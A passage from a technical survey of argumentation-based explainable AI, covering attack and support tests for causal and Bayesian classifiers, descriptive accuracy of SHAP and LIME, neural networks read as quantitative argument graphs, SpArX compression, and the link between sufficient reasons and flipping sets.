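Researchers in argumentation usually start with a graph and ask whether a gradual semantics treats it sensibly. One requirement is bi-variate reinforcement: strengthening an attacker must not strengthen the argument it attacks, and strengthening a supporter must not weaken the argument it supports. Rago and colleagues invert this requirement. They treat the values that the model calculates as if they were strengths under some gradual semantics, and then look for pairs of variables that behave like an attacker and its target, or like a supporter and its target. The procedure has four steps:

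1. Take the model's variables, or those that interest the user, as the arguments.
2. Draw an influence from X to Y wherever the model uses X directly to calculate Y.
3. Choose the types of relation that the explanation should contain, and write a yes-or-no test for each type. Rago and colleagues call the set of tests an explanation mould.
4. Fix the input and apply the tests to every influence. An influence that passes the test for attack becomes an attack, one that passes the test for support becomes a support, and any other influence drops out of the graph.

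Rago, Baroni and Toni (2022), in *Explaining Causal Models with Argumentation*, work this out for structural causal models, in which some variables get their values from outside and equations determine the rest. Suppose X has the current value x, and let y(x′) be the value of Y when someone sets X to x′ and leaves the rest of the input alone. X supports Y if

- y(x′) ≥ y(x) for every x′ above x,
- y(x′) ≤ y(x) for every x′ below x, and
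- at least one of these inequalities is strict.

For an attack, the inequalities between y(x′) and y(x) are reversed. The last condition excludes variables that have no effect, which would otherwise count as both attackers and supporters.

In their example, a group of friends outside a pizzeria will go in if it seems properly Italian, and it does if the menu spells "margherita" correctly and has no pineapple. When both conditions hold, correct spelling supports "Italian", pineapple attacks it, and "Italian" supports going in. If the spelling is correct but the menu has pineapple, the spelling no longer supports anything, because a misspelling would make no further difference. If the menu has both faults, neither spelling nor pineapple is related to "Italian", because correcting one fault would not be enough.

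Rago and colleagues prove that each input produces exactly one graph for a given choice of variables, that the graph has no cycles, and that no influence is both an attack and a support. If every variable is binary, changing any attacker or supporter always changes its target, so the graph can also be used to reason about counterfactuals. These guarantees are useful but unsurprising, since most follow directly from the test or from the structure of the causal model.

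The labels can seem odd at first. Pineapple attacks "Italian" even when there is none on the menu, because the label describes what would happen if the variable's value rose. Many people would more naturally say that the absence of pineapple supports "Italian". The 2021 paper mentions this reading as an alternative. The choice matters in practice because a test based on rising and falling values needs variables whose values have an order, which colours and job titles do not.

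### Applying the test to classifiers

Rago and colleagues treat a classifier as a causal model by letting the input features take their values from outside the model and drawing an influence from every feature to every class. The model's equations are whatever the classifier calculates, so the method can treat the classifier as a black box. "Causal" here means only that changing an input to the classifier changes its output. A refused loan applicant could use the graph to see which features to increase (the supporters of approval) and which to reduce (the attackers), but the graph doesn't show whether one feature can change in real life without the others.

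*Explaining classifiers' outputs with causal models and argumentation*, by Rago, Russo and colleagues (2023), tests the method on Bayesian and neural network classifiers. The method did better than a popular alternative at highlighting specific relations between features and classes, and at generating counterfactual explanations by one common metric. These results cover only two kinds of model and one measure of counterfactual quality, so they don't establish a general advantage over feature attribution. D'Agostino, D'Asaro and Larese, who edited the journal issue, describe the results as promising but preliminary in *Advancing the Boundaries of Formal Argumentation* (2023).

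### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network has a graph, but its arrows do not show which observations count for or against a conclusion, and people without statistical training find the calculations hard to follow. *A Two-phase Method for Extracting Explanatory Arguments from Bayesian Networks* (Timmer, Meyer and colleagues, 2017) is concerned with criminal trials, where misread forensic evidence has contributed to miscarriages of justice.

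Their method first builds a support graph around a variable of interest, such as the suspect's guilt. Čyras and colleagues explain that the support relation comes from each variable's Markov blanket, the smallest set of variables whose values, once known, make the rest of the network irrelevant to it. The method then uses the observations to build arguments along the support graph. Separating these steps saves work, because an earlier version enumerated every rule in the network, including many that led to conclusions nobody had asked about. But a support graph has no attacks, and it describes the network before any observations.

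*Influence-Driven Explanations for Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Rago, Albini and colleagues, 2020) labels the influences for a particular case. In its example, a classifier uses temperature and air pressure to predict rain, then uses wind, temperature and the predicted rain to decide whether to play outside. The network's arrows run from rain to temperature and pressure, but the influences run the other way because the classifier infers rain from the observations.

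Under their strict test, X supports Y if changing X to any other value would lower the probability of Y's current value, and attacks Y if any such change would raise it. By this test, the absence of pineapple supports "Italian". With low wind, medium temperature and low pressure, the classifier predicts rain and advises against playing outside. Low pressure supports rain and rain supports staying in, while low wind and medium temperature both attack staying in.

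Medium temperature has no relation to rain under the strict test. High temperature would make rain more likely, but low temperature would leave its probability the same, and for an attack the test requires every alternative to raise it. A weaker test compares the probability of rain at the current value with its average over the alternatives, weighted by how common they are, and under this test medium temperature attacks rain.

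The choice between the tests matters most when variables have many values. With yes-or-no variables, the two tests always agree. On the Emotions dataset, which has 72 input features and six possible labels, the strict test labelled about 16% of the influences and the weaker one about 81%. The strict test gives a firmer guarantee but leaves most of the influences out of the graph.

Rago and colleagues can also express SHAP and another attribution method, LIME, in the same format. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs near the case and uses its weights as scores. The relations then run straight from inputs to outputs, and the sign of the score determines the label. Rain disappears from the explanation, so a reader cannot see that air pressure matters only because it indicates rain. The strict test also needs fewer predictions than LIME. It takes fewer than 60 to label all the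 influences in Child, a network whose outputs include a diagnosis, while LIME samples 5,000 by default.

### Descriptive accuracy

Albini, Rago and colleagues (2023), in *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation*, turn these tests into a standard for judging other methods. An explanation has descriptive accuracy if its contents correspond to how the model works. They define three versions for probabilistic classifiers:

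- Naive descriptive accuracy requires that, for every feature in the explanation, at least one change to that feature alone would alter the probability of the output.
- Structural descriptive accuracy requires every relation in the explanation to be a direct dependence in the model.
- Dialectical descriptive accuracy requires that every other value of a positive reason would lower the probability of the output, and that every other value of a negative reason would raise it.

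The naive and dialectical versions also apply to relations with intermediate variables. An explanation that is dialectically accurate is always naively accurate too.

SHAP can fail even the naive version. In a small example by Albini and colleagues, a classifier uses four yes-or-no facts about the economy to predict whether a "problematic external event" is happening. SHAP gives a currency devaluation a score of +0.03, although removing the devaluation would leave the probability unchanged at 0.60. The positive score for savings in the loan example fails in the same way, because losing the savings alone changes nothing.

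This second case may not be a fault. Savings are part of a sufficient reason, so they are relevant by the standard that Létoffé and colleagues used against SHAP. They fail the naive version because it tests only one change at a time. An explanation can therefore violate naive descriptive accuracy by mentioning either a fact that has no bearing on the decision or one whose role another fact could fill.

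Albini and colleagues propose DARX, an explanation that contains exactly the model's direct dependences that pass the dialectical test. It satisfies all three versions by construction. They also adapt SHAP and LIME to explain each intermediate variable from its direct inputs, stage by stage, which guarantees structural accuracy but not the other two.

They then measured how often the attribution methods violate each version, averaging over 100 inputs for each of seven classifiers. Three are single Bayesian classifiers, and the other four are chains, in which one classifier's output becomes an input to another. The table shows the percentage of reasons that violate each version, with SHAP before the slash and LIME after it.

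| Data | Classifier | Naive | Structural | Dialectical | Dialectical, stage by stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | Naive Bayes | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 16.4 / 17.1 | Same |
| German | Naive Bayes | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 54.6 / 49.6 | Same |
| California | Tree-augmented naive Bayes | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 16.8 / 16.8 | Same |
| Insurance | Chain of Bayesian classifiers | 0 / 59.6 | 67.1 / 89.3 | 78.8 / 93.1 | 41.8 / 42.6 |
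| Child | Chain of Bayesian classifiers | 0 / 63.7 | 71.0 / 89.6 | 75.4 / 91.2 | 21.2 / 21.2 |
| HELOC | Chain of decision trees | 51.8 / 62.2 | 100 / 100 | 94.4 / 97.9 | 77.9 / 82.1 |
| LendingClub | Chain of decision trees | 16.2 / 73.0 | 100 / 100 | 94.5 / 98.6 | 52.3 / 57.6 |

SHAP violates the naive version only on the decision trees, probably because almost any change to a feature moves a Bayesian classifier's probability a little, while a decision tree often ignores a feature completely for a given case. The structural violations come from the format of the explanations, since both methods connect inputs directly to final outputs even where the model goes through an intermediate variable. On the chains, working stage by stage reduces the dialectical violations, from 75.4% to 21.2% for SHAP on Child. Skipping the intermediate variables seems to cause many of these violations.

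On the Shuttle and German datasets, most dialectical violations probably concern features for which neither label would have been correct, so the high rates do not mean that SHAP gets the direction wrong that often. In the 2020 paper, the strict test left 16.4% of the influences unlabelled in a naive Bayes classifier for the Shuttle data, and SHAP's violation rate on that data is also 16.4%. For the German data, the unlabelled share was 48.4%, close to the violation rates of 54.6% and 49.6%. SHAP and LIME assign a sign to such features anyway, whereas DARX leaves them out. This avoids misleading labels, but readers of a DARX graph may not learn that those features matter.

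Albini and colleagues also ran a user study to test whether the dialectical version matches how people read explanations. They recruited 72 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, of whom 40 passed the attention checks. Each participant saw six DARX graphs for the Shuttle classifier, with green arrows marked "+", red arrows marked "−" and the predicted probability of the recommended control mode. They asked participants how this probability would change if the graph gained another positive or negative reason. Participants mostly answered that a positive reason would raise it and a negative one would lower it, far more often than if they had answered at random. The most consistent participants gave these answers most often.

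This supports the basic assumption that people expect a reason marked "+" to raise the probability. It supports the strict definition less strongly, because participants considered the addition of an arrow, not a change in a feature's value, and nobody asked them whether every alternative value should have the opposite effect. The study did not compare DARX with SHAP or LIME, so it gives no evidence that any of the three helps people understand the classifier better than the others.

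### When features interact

All these tests change one variable at a time, and Rago and colleagues say their reinforcement test is not meant for effects that need several changes at once. To show what this leaves out, the table applies the reinforcement test to all eight possible applicants under the loan rule.

| Applicant has | Decision | Supporters of "approve" |
|---|---|---|
| Income, savings, guarantor | Approve | Income |
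| Income, savings | Approve | Income, savings |
| Income, guarantor | Approve | Income, guarantor |
| Income | Refuse | Savings, guarantor |
| Savings, guarantor | Refuse | Income |
| Savings | Refuse | Income |
| Guarantor | Refuse | Income |
| Nothing | Refuse | None |

Every entry is correct, but the explanations give little information in the cases where people most need it. The applicant with all three facts learns only that income matters, although income alone would not have been enough for approval. The applicant with none of them gets an empty graph because no single improvement would lead to approval.

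One could ask for a single graph that holds for every applicant. *On the Tradeoff Between Correctness and Completeness in Argumentative Explainable AI* (Potyka, Yin and Toni, 2022) considers a graph in which a feature supports a class only if adding the feature raises the probability of that class whatever the other features are. For the loan rule, this graph has no relations, because savings make no difference to someone without an income, and income makes no difference to someone with neither savings nor a guarantor. If a supporter must only sometimes raise the probability and never lower it, all three facts are supporters. But separate supports cannot show that savings count only if there is an income.

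Exclusive-or is harder still. Its output is 1 if exactly one of two features, A and B, is present. Applied to one input at a time, the reinforcement test gives these results:

- With neither feature present, both support the output.
- With both present, both attack it.
- With only A present, A supports the output and B attacks it.
- With only B present, B supports the output and A attacks it.

Each graph is correct for its own input but can easily mislead a reader. Someone who starts with neither feature and sees two supporters might add both, and the output would still be 0. The guarantee covers only changing one feature while the other stays the same. The looser test does not help, since each feature raises the output in some cases and lowers it in others, so a graph for all inputs has no relations under either test. The strict test on current values makes both features supporters of the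 current output for every input, because changing either one would always reverse it. The graph is therefore always the same and shows nothing about how A and B combine.

Potyka and colleagues use exclusive-or to distinguish correctness from completeness. A graph is correct if every relation in it has the effect that its label implies, so an empty graph is correct. A graph is complete if it contains every effect. They conjecture that a graph with one argument per feature can be both correct and complete only if the classifier is strongly monotonic, meaning roughly that each feature pushes a class's probability in the same direction whatever the values of the other features. Many real features do not behave this way. For example, a drug may help most patients but harm those with a particular condition, and an applicant's education may matter to a lender only if their income is low.

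A numerical feature can cause the same difficulty without any interaction. For example, both very low and very high blood pressure can raise a predicted health risk. The reinforcement test then fails even for a single patient, because it considers every possible value of the feature. Potyka and colleagues suggest dividing the range into intervals and giving each its own argument. The dividing points are easy to find in a set of decision trees, which already contain thresholds, but hard to find in a large neural network. Intervals that are too wide may lead to wrong labels or missed effects, while intervals that are too narrow make the graph needlessly large.

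For interactions, they suggest arguments about combinations of features, or relations that start from a set of arguments instead of a single one. The loan rule then needs only two joint supports, one from income and savings and the other from income and a guarantor. Exclusive-or also needs two, one from "A is present" and "B is absent", and the other from "B is present" and "A is absent". These graphs are exact and, with so few features, easy to read. With 20 yes-or-no features, however, there are 190 pairs with four combinations each, which makes 760 possible arguments for pairs alone. *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks* (2021) instead measures the effects of inference steps to decide when a complex argument can be split into simpler ones.

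Another option is to give each argument a logical formula that specifies which combinations of the arguments connected to it make it acceptable. Such graphs are called abstract dialectical frameworks. A formula can express any interaction, but the formula for "approve" would be "income AND (savings OR a guarantor)". This is the rule itself, so the graph would add nothing to it.

Ordinary attacks are also enough if the graph can include arguments that are not features, such as the two objections in the loan graph. For exclusive-or, one objection is "neither is present", which A and B each attack. The other is "both are present", which the absence of either feature attacks. This works for any rule over yes-or-no features, but the number of objections can grow very quickly. If the output is 1 whenever an odd number of n features are present, the graph needs a separate objection for each combination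 with an even number, or 2ⁿ⁻¹ in total (512 for ten features). Potyka and colleagues see a similar problem with translating a neural network exactly into an argument graph, because the result is correct and complete but may be no easier to understand than the network.

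## Neural networks read as argument graphs

The tests in the previous section find attacks and supports by changing one variable and observing another. In a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a common kind of neural network, the trained parameters give these relations directly. An MLP has layers of units called neurons, and each neuron sends a number, its activation, to neurons in the next layer. *Interpreting Neural Networks as Quantitative Argumentation Frameworks* (Potyka, 2020; conference version 2021) shows that an MLP is already a QBAF with weighted attacks and supports.

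### The correspondence

A neuron multiplies each incoming activation by the weight of the connection, adds up the results and a constant of its own, the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. Potyka uses the logistic function, φ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The parts of the network and the graph match as follows:

| Network | Argument graph |
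|---|---|
| Neuron | Argument |
| Connection with a positive weight | Support |
| Connection with a negative weight | Attack |
| Value of an input feature | Base score of an input argument |
| Bias b of any other neuron | Base score φ(b) |
| Activation | Final strength |

For an argument a with base score β(a), the final strength is

σ(a) = φ( ln[β(a)/(1 − β(a))] + Σ w(b,a)·σ(b) ),

where the sum runs over the attackers and supporters b of a. The logarithm turns the base score back into the bias. An argument with no attackers or supporters keeps its base score, because the sum is then 0. Calculating the strengths from the inputs upwards repeats the network's own calculation, so the equivalence is exact.

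It depends on the activation function having an inverse. Many networks use ReLU, which has no inverse because it replaces all negative sums with 0. Kim and Lee (2025), in *ILLC*, use a substitute from earlier work, but it never returns a negative number, so a ReLU neuron with a negative bias has no exact counterpart.

Exclusive-or, with its two features A and B, is again a good small example. Suppose a network has two hidden neurons: "at least one", with a bias of −3, and "both", with a bias of −9. A and B each connect to the two hidden neurons with a weight of 6. The output has a bias of −4, and "at least one" connects to it with a weight of 8 and "both" with −8. In the graph, A and B support the two hidden arguments, "at least one" supports the output, and "both" attacks it.

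| Features present | Strength of "at least one" | Strength of "both" | Strength of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.047 | 0.0001 | 0.026 |
| A or B alone | 0.953 | 0.047 | 0.962 |
| A and B | 0.9999 | 0.953 | 0.026 |

With A alone, for instance, "at least one" has strength φ(6 − 3) = 0.953, "both" has φ(6 − 9) = 0.047, and the output has φ(8 × 0.953 − 8 × 0.047 − 4) = 0.962. Each relation's label depends only on the sign of a weight, so the relations are the same for every input, unlike those in a graph that links the features directly to the output.

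A graph can represent a neural network exactly without making the rule it computes easy to see. A single neuron can compute the loan rule if income has a weight of 4, savings and guarantor have weights of 2, and the bias is −5. "Approve" then has a base score of 0.007. Its strength is 0.95 for an applicant with all three facts and 0.73 for one with income and either of the others. No other applicant gets more than 0.27. Three plain supporters could not capture the rule under DF-QuAD, but edge weights and a low base score make it possible. However, the drawing shows only three supports, so readers have to do the arithmetic to learn that savings can't lead to approval without an income.

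Potyka also tested the network's formula against 14 properties that researchers want from a gradual semantics. With all weights set to 1 or −1, it satisfies them all, except that a base score of exactly 0 or 1 can never change. DF-QuAD and Euler-based semantics, which were designed for argumentation, do worse. But most of these properties follow from adding up inputs and applying an increasing function, so satisfying them is not evidence that a trained network reasons by argument.

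Reading graphs as neural networks may be more useful than reading networks as graphs, in which Potyka saw no immediate benefit for machine learning. People can draw a small graph from what they know about a problem, treat it as a sparse network and learn its base scores and weights from data by backpropagation, the standard training method. If the graph has cycles, the strengths always settle when the largest weight times the largest number of attackers and supporters of any argument is below 4. In one of Potyka's examples this product is 4.2, and the strengths oscillate forever.

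### Old numbers in a new structure

An input argument's base score is the feature's value, so its gradient-based score is the derivative of the network's output with respect to that feature. This is the input gradient, which practitioners already use as a feature attribution. Similarly, removing a hidden argument is equivalent to setting the corresponding neuron's activation to 0.

The graph shows the separate paths by which an input affects the output, which a single gradient score does not. With only A present in the exclusive-or network, the gradient for A is 0, although removing A would reduce the output from 0.962 to 0.026. The graph shows two paths from A that cancel out. A small increase in A raises the output through "at least one" at a rate of 0.079 and lowers it through "both" at the same rate. An engineer could also calculate both rates from the network with the chain rule.

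For hidden arguments, the translation changes the scale of the scores. In the same case, the gradient-based score of "at least one" is 0.29 and that of "both" is −106, even though equal small changes to the two neurons' biases would have equal and opposite effects on the output. The scores differ so much in size because the base score of "both" is so close to 0 that a tiny increase in it corresponds to a large increase in the bias. Ranking hidden arguments by these scores can therefore reflect the choice of units more than how the network works.

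### Shrinking the graph

Exact graphs soon become too large to read. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (2025) gives the example of a network with 8 inputs, hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 neurons, and one output. A network of this size suits a simple task such as predicting diabetes from a few measurements, but its graph has 65 arguments and 904 attacks and supports.

Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni address this in *SpArX* (2023), short for "sparse argumentative explanations". Their method compresses the network before translating it:

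1. Run a dataset through the network and record every neuron's activations.
2. In each hidden layer, group neurons whose activations are similar.
3. Merge each group into one neuron, whose bias is the average of the members' biases.
4. Set the weight between two merged neurons by averaging each source neuron's weights to the target group, then adding up these averages over the source group.
5. Translate the smaller network into a QBAF.

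If the neurons in every group have identical activations on the data, merging them changes nothing on that data, because two source neurons with the same activation have the same effect as one neuron with their combined weight. Merging neurons with different activations can ruin the network's output. For example, merging "at least one" and "both" in the exclusive-or network cancels their outgoing weights of 8 and −8, so the output is 0.018 for every input.

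A global explanation uses one compressed graph for the whole dataset. A local explanation gives more weight to data near a particular case, and adjusts the merged weights accordingly. Kim and Lee set out three measures for judging the result:

- Input-output unfaithfulness adds up the squared differences between the outputs of the original and the compressed network. The local version gives nearby cases more weight.
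- Structural unfaithfulness compares each original neuron's activation with that of the merged neuron that replaces it, again adding up the squared differences.
- Cognitive complexity multiplies together the numbers of merged neurons in the hidden layers.

The structural measure matters because two networks can produce the same outputs in different ways. *SpArX* compares the method with LIME and with Hessian-aware pruning, which deletes the parts of a network that affect its performance least. Rago reports that SpArX was more faithful than these baselines. The advantage over LIME is unsurprising because a compressed copy of a network can imitate it more flexibly than LIME's simple model.

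SpArX groups the neurons of every layer by their activations in the original network, so it doesn't account for the errors caused by merging earlier layers. Kim and Lee instead compress one layer, run the data through the compressed layer, and group the next layer's neurons by their new activations. They tested this on a breast cancer dataset with 569 samples and 30 features, using nine networks with 5 to 20 hidden layers of 100 to 500 neurons each, at a compression rate of 80%.

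For global explanations, Kim and Lee's method lowered input-output unfaithfulness in six of the nine networks and tied with SpArX in the other three. The largest improvement was from 0.0337 to 0.0137. Structural unfaithfulness fell in all nine, but by less than 10% in each. Two local structural scores became slightly worse. Kim and Lee overstate some of the gains. For example, they describe a fall from 0.0079 to 0.0044 as an improvement of about 79%, but it is a reduction of 44%.

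The experiment also shows that compression is far from producing a readable graph. If compression leaves 20 neurons in each of five hidden layers, the cognitive complexity is still 20⁵, or 3.2 million. Kim and Lee acknowledge that engineers rarely stack so many fully connected layers. Their paper includes no example explanation from the compressed networks.

### What survives compression

People who use a compressed graph usually want to know which arguments and relations matter most in the original network. Peacock, Mansi and colleagues tested whether SpArX preserves this information in *On the Impact of Sparsification on Quantitative Argumentative Explanations in Neural Networks*. They calculated gradient-based scores for arguments and Shapley-based scores for relations, before and after compression. To compare the original scores with the compressed graph's scores, they averaged the original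 scores within each group of merged neurons. The table shows their results at 80% compression.

| Dataset | Arguments: rank correlation | Arguments: top ten kept | Relations: rank correlation | Relations: top ten kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 0.859 | 73% | 0.857 | 39% |
| Diabetes | 0.968 | 59% | 0.696 | 49% |
| Cancer | 0.874 | 60% | 0.724 | 28% |
| COMPAS | 0.985 | 60% | 0.779 | 62% |

Peacock and colleagues conclude that compression preserves argument scores well and relation scores badly. The two results are not fully comparable, because relation scores take so long to calculate that the networks used for them had at most 10 neurons per layer, compared with 100 for the argument scores. Both sets of scores also leave out the edge weights, which a graph needs to reproduce the network exactly.

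Even so, the weak result for relations is a serious problem for this approach, because compression is meant to make attacks and supports visible. The relations that look most important in the compressed graph are often not the most important in the network.

### Graphs built with other explanation methods

Another way to keep the graph manageable is to choose a few layers of the network and use an existing explanation method to determine how their neurons are related. Albini, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2020) do this in *Deep Argumentative Explanations*. They select neurons or groups of neurons, turn the influences between them into attacks and supports, and display the strongest arguments in a form people can understand.

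One of their examples is a network that sorts news articles by topic. The arguments are the words of the article, 20 filters that each respond to certain short phrases, and the predicted topic. They derive the relations and strengths using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the output backwards through the network. Each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 0.9 and two inputs that contribute 3 and −1 to its sum. Leaving the bias aside, the sum is 2, so the inputs receive 3/2 and −1/2 of the relevance, or 1.35 and −0.45. The first input becomes a supporter of strength 1.35 and the second an attacker of strength 0.45.

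In this example, the argument's strength equals its supporter's strength minus its attacker's. Albini and colleagues call this property additive monotonicity, and it lets them treat relevance as a kind of dialectical strength. Rago describes a 2021 paper by Sukpanichnant and colleagues that develops the idea by interpreting an existing explanation method as a gradual semantics for graphs of neural networks.

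But relevance in LRP flows in the opposite direction to argument, because the conclusion determines the strengths of its supporters and attackers. If a reader rejects one of the words, they cannot reliably work out the new prediction from the graph and have to run the network again. SHAP scores have the same limitation. The graph also cannot be more faithful to the network than the relevance scores it comes from.

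Intermediate arguments provide information that a list of input scores lacks. Albini and colleagues compared pairs of similar inputs with similar outputs and found that the activations of the intermediate neurons differed by 19% to 41% on average. The strengths in their graphs also differed, but these differences were 32% to 56% smaller when they considered only pairs whose intermediate activations were also similar. They call this correspondence between strengths and activations deep-fidelity.

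A graph can be large even when it includes only a few layers. For VGG16, a well-known image classifier, Albini and colleagues select only the pixels, the 512 filters of the last convolutional layer and the predicted class. They take the supports from Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the regions of an image that favour a class, and leave out attacks. Because a pixel becomes a separate argument for each filter it influences, one graph has 1,472,224 arguments, although the user sees only eight of the filters.

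*Argflow* (Dejl, He and colleagues, 2021) turned this approach into a toolkit. Its Python library extracts a graph from a network and an input, and its web portal displays the graph as a diagram or a conversation. Developers can add their own rules for extracting relations and their own ways of picturing neurons. The drawback of this flexibility is that two developers can draw different graphs of the same prediction by choosing different layers or rules.

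In *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers* (2025), Kori, Rago and Toni explain a prediction without using the network's connections. Instead, two agents debate the prediction, each arguing for a different class. An agent can interpret the other's contribution differently from how the other presented it. They measure whether the agents reach a consensus and how far they persuade each other, and report that the debates are more faithful to the classifier than conventional explanations. Because the debate is not a translation of the network, the evidence for its faithfulness comes from such experiments.

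### Comparison with mechanistic interpretability

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what a network's internal parts represent and how they produce its behaviour. They look for features, meaning properties that the network represents internally, and for circuits, which are groups of connected features that carry out a calculation. Albini and colleagues cite an early example from 2018, in which Olah and colleagues found positive and negative connections between concepts in an image classifier.

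More recent work produces graphs that look even more like weighted argument graphs. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic replace parts of a language model with a more interpretable substitute, then graph how features increase or decrease one another's activations on a particular prompt. One could call the increases supports and the decreases attacks without changing any of the numbers. The two fields therefore differ mainly in that argumentation researchers have mostly studied the properties of the graph, while interpretability researchers have mostly studied what its nodes mean.

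Both kinds of graph can be used to predict the effects of interventions. With an exact QBAF of a perceptron, these predictions are always correct. When A and B are both present in the exclusive-or network, removing "both" from the graph raises the output's strength from 0.026 to 0.982, and switching off the corresponding neuron has exactly the same effect. A simplified graph's predictions need to be tested by experiment. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers commonly suppress or amplify a feature and check whether the model responds as the graph predicts. Research on SpArX has mostly compared outputs and activations.

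Peacock and colleagues come closest to an intervention test. They search a compressed graph for new edge weights that would give an output a desired strength, then transfer these weights to the original network. The output moved closer to the target in 80% to 99.5% of cases, depending on the dataset and the level of compression, but reached it in only 2% to 21%. The low success rate is partly due to a scaling error. To transfer a weight between two groups of neurons, they divide it by the number of connections between the groups. SpArX adds up weights over the source group but averages them over the target group, so they should divide only by the size of the source group. If the target group has four neurons, the transferred weights are a quarter of the correct size. The weights are still a good starting point for a new search. At 90% compression, they reduced the average running time by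 43% to 87% in networks with at least 500 connections.

Albini and colleagues define one of their relations by an intervention. A neuron gives "critical support" to another if switching off the first would also switch off the second. But they test this by subtracting the first neuron's contribution from the second's activation, when they should subtract it from the sum that goes into the activation function. Suppose this sum is 2, the function is tanh and the first neuron contributes 1. The second neuron's activation is 0.96, and subtracting 1 makes it negative, so the support counts as critical under their test. Without the first neuron, however, the sum would be 1 and the activation 0.76, so the second neuron would stay on.

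### Whether a merged neuron is an argument

In Dung's theory, anything that attacks or is attacked by something can be an argument, so a neuron can be one. In an explanation, readers must also know what an argument means before they can accept or dispute it. "At least one" is a meaningful argument in the exclusive-or network because the weights were chosen to give it that meaning, but training does not guarantee that a neuron will have a meaning readers can understand.

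Some trained neurons have a recognisable meaning. Albini and colleagues showed people a cloud of the phrases that most strongly activate one of the filters in the news classifier, and asked which topic it suggested. Over 97% of the answers named a topic that the filter strongly supports. People found it harder to say what the filter detects. When asked to pick the one phrase out of four that strongly activated it, they were right 65.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This is a favourable case, because these filters cover no more than four words at a time and the network had classified the articles correctly and with high confidence.

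Merged neurons are harder to interpret as arguments. Peacock and colleagues illustrate SpArX with a small network that identifies species of iris. For one flower, three neurons in the second hidden layer have activations of 0.02, 0.00 and 1.00. The compressed graph replaces them with a single argument of strength 0.0001, and the outputs hardly change. The argument is almost completely rejected even though one of the neurons it represents is fully active, so it does not describe what those neurons were doing.

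A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so interpretability researchers look for features as patterns across many neurons and use methods such as sparse autoencoders to separate them. SpArX merges whole neurons, so it cannot separate meanings mixed within one neuron, and it may mix in more. The formal theory does not require the arguments to be neurons. Features whose meanings researchers have tested would be better candidates, and the graph would show how they strengthen or weaken one another.

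### Transformers

SpArX and its successor by Kim and Lee cover only multilayer perceptrons. Albini and colleagues extend their approach, which is less exact, to convolutional networks. In 2024, Rago knew of no argumentative abstraction of the transformer, the architecture behind large language models.

Potyka's correspondence does not apply directly to transformers, because it assumes that every attack and support has a fixed weight. A transformer's attention mechanism calculates how much each token (a word or part of a word) draws on the others, so the strengths of these connections change from one text to the next. Ameisen and colleagues deal with this by holding the attention pattern fixed for one prompt. Doing the same would help build an argument graph for that prompt, but the graph would not explain why the model attended to some words and not others.

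Transformers also have connections that skip layers. The translation still works, since Potyka's semantics applies to any graph without cycles, but Kim and Lee expect these connections to make grouping neurons more complicated. They also expect normalisation layers, which rescale activations, to need further processing.

Rago suggests a simpler alternative: putting an argumentative "wrapper" around a language model instead of translating its internal workings. The 2026 method for LLM decision-making that uses DF-QuAD takes this approach. Its graph contains statements that a person can read and dispute, but it does not show how the model's neurons produced them. As of late 2026, the exact correspondence therefore does not extend to the models that people most often want explained.

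## Sufficient reasons and logical explanations

An exact argument graph of a neural network can be too large to read. Logical explanations are also exact, but they leave out the model's calculation and give only the feature values that determine the output. A set of features is sufficient if its values guarantee the output, and a sufficient reason is a minimal sufficient set. The loan applicant with an income, savings and a guarantor has two sufficient reasons, {income, savings} and {income, guarantor}.

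A flipping set is a minimal set of features whose values can be changed to alter the output while all other features stay the same. For this applicant, the flipping sets are {income} and {savings, guarantor}. Much of the literature calls flipping sets contrastive explanations, although they need not specify which other outcome would result.

### Hitting sets

A hitting set for a family of sets contains at least one member of each set. Income alone hits both sufficient reasons, and without income, both savings and the guarantor are needed. The minimal hitting sets of the sufficient reasons are therefore {income} and {savings, guarantor}, which are exactly the flipping sets. Conversely, the minimal hitting sets of the flipping sets are {income, savings} and {income, guarantor}, which are the sufficient reasons.

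*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) proves this duality for classifiers in general. If the output can change while the features in a set X stay fixed, some flipping set lies entirely outside X. So X is sufficient exactly when it shares at least one feature with every flipping set, and the minimal sets that do this are the sufficient reasons. The same argument in reverse shows that changing a set of features can flip the output exactly when that set shares at least one feature with every sufficient reason.

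A complete list of either kind therefore determines the other. As *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) notes, a feature also belongs to some sufficient reason exactly when it belongs to some flipping set. But a user rarely gets the complete list, and someone who sees only {income, savings} cannot tell that a guarantor would have been enough in place of savings. One list can also take longer to compute than the other. For a decision tree with yes-or-no features, *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows how to find all the flipping sets in polynomial time, whereas finding all the sufficient reasons in polynomial time is not possible.

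### Reasons as arguments

Amgoud (2021), in *Explaining Black-Box Classifiers*, turns sufficient reasons into arguments. An argument for a class c is a pair ⟨H, c⟩, where H is a minimal set of feature values such that every input containing H gets class c. H is the premises and c the claim. An argument against c has the same form, except that every input containing H gets some other class. The loan rule has four arguments:

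- ⟨{income, savings}, approve⟩
- ⟨{income, guarantor}, approve⟩
- ⟨{no income}, refuse⟩
- ⟨{no savings, no guarantor}, refuse⟩

With only two classes, the arguments for refusal are also the arguments against approval. An applicant's sufficient reasons are the premises of the arguments that support the decision and fit the applicant. Amgoud proves a version of the duality here too, in which the premises of the arguments for a class are the smallest sets of values that contradict every argument against that class.

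Two arguments attack each other if they support different classes and their premises are compatible. None of the four loan arguments attack each other, because if two opposing arguments had compatible premises, some input would satisfy both and the classifier would have to give it two classes. When the arguments come from the whole input space, the graph therefore has no attacks and every argument is acceptable. The arguments represent the reasons exactly, but the graph adds no information to the list of reasons.

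### Conflicts between reasons from a sample

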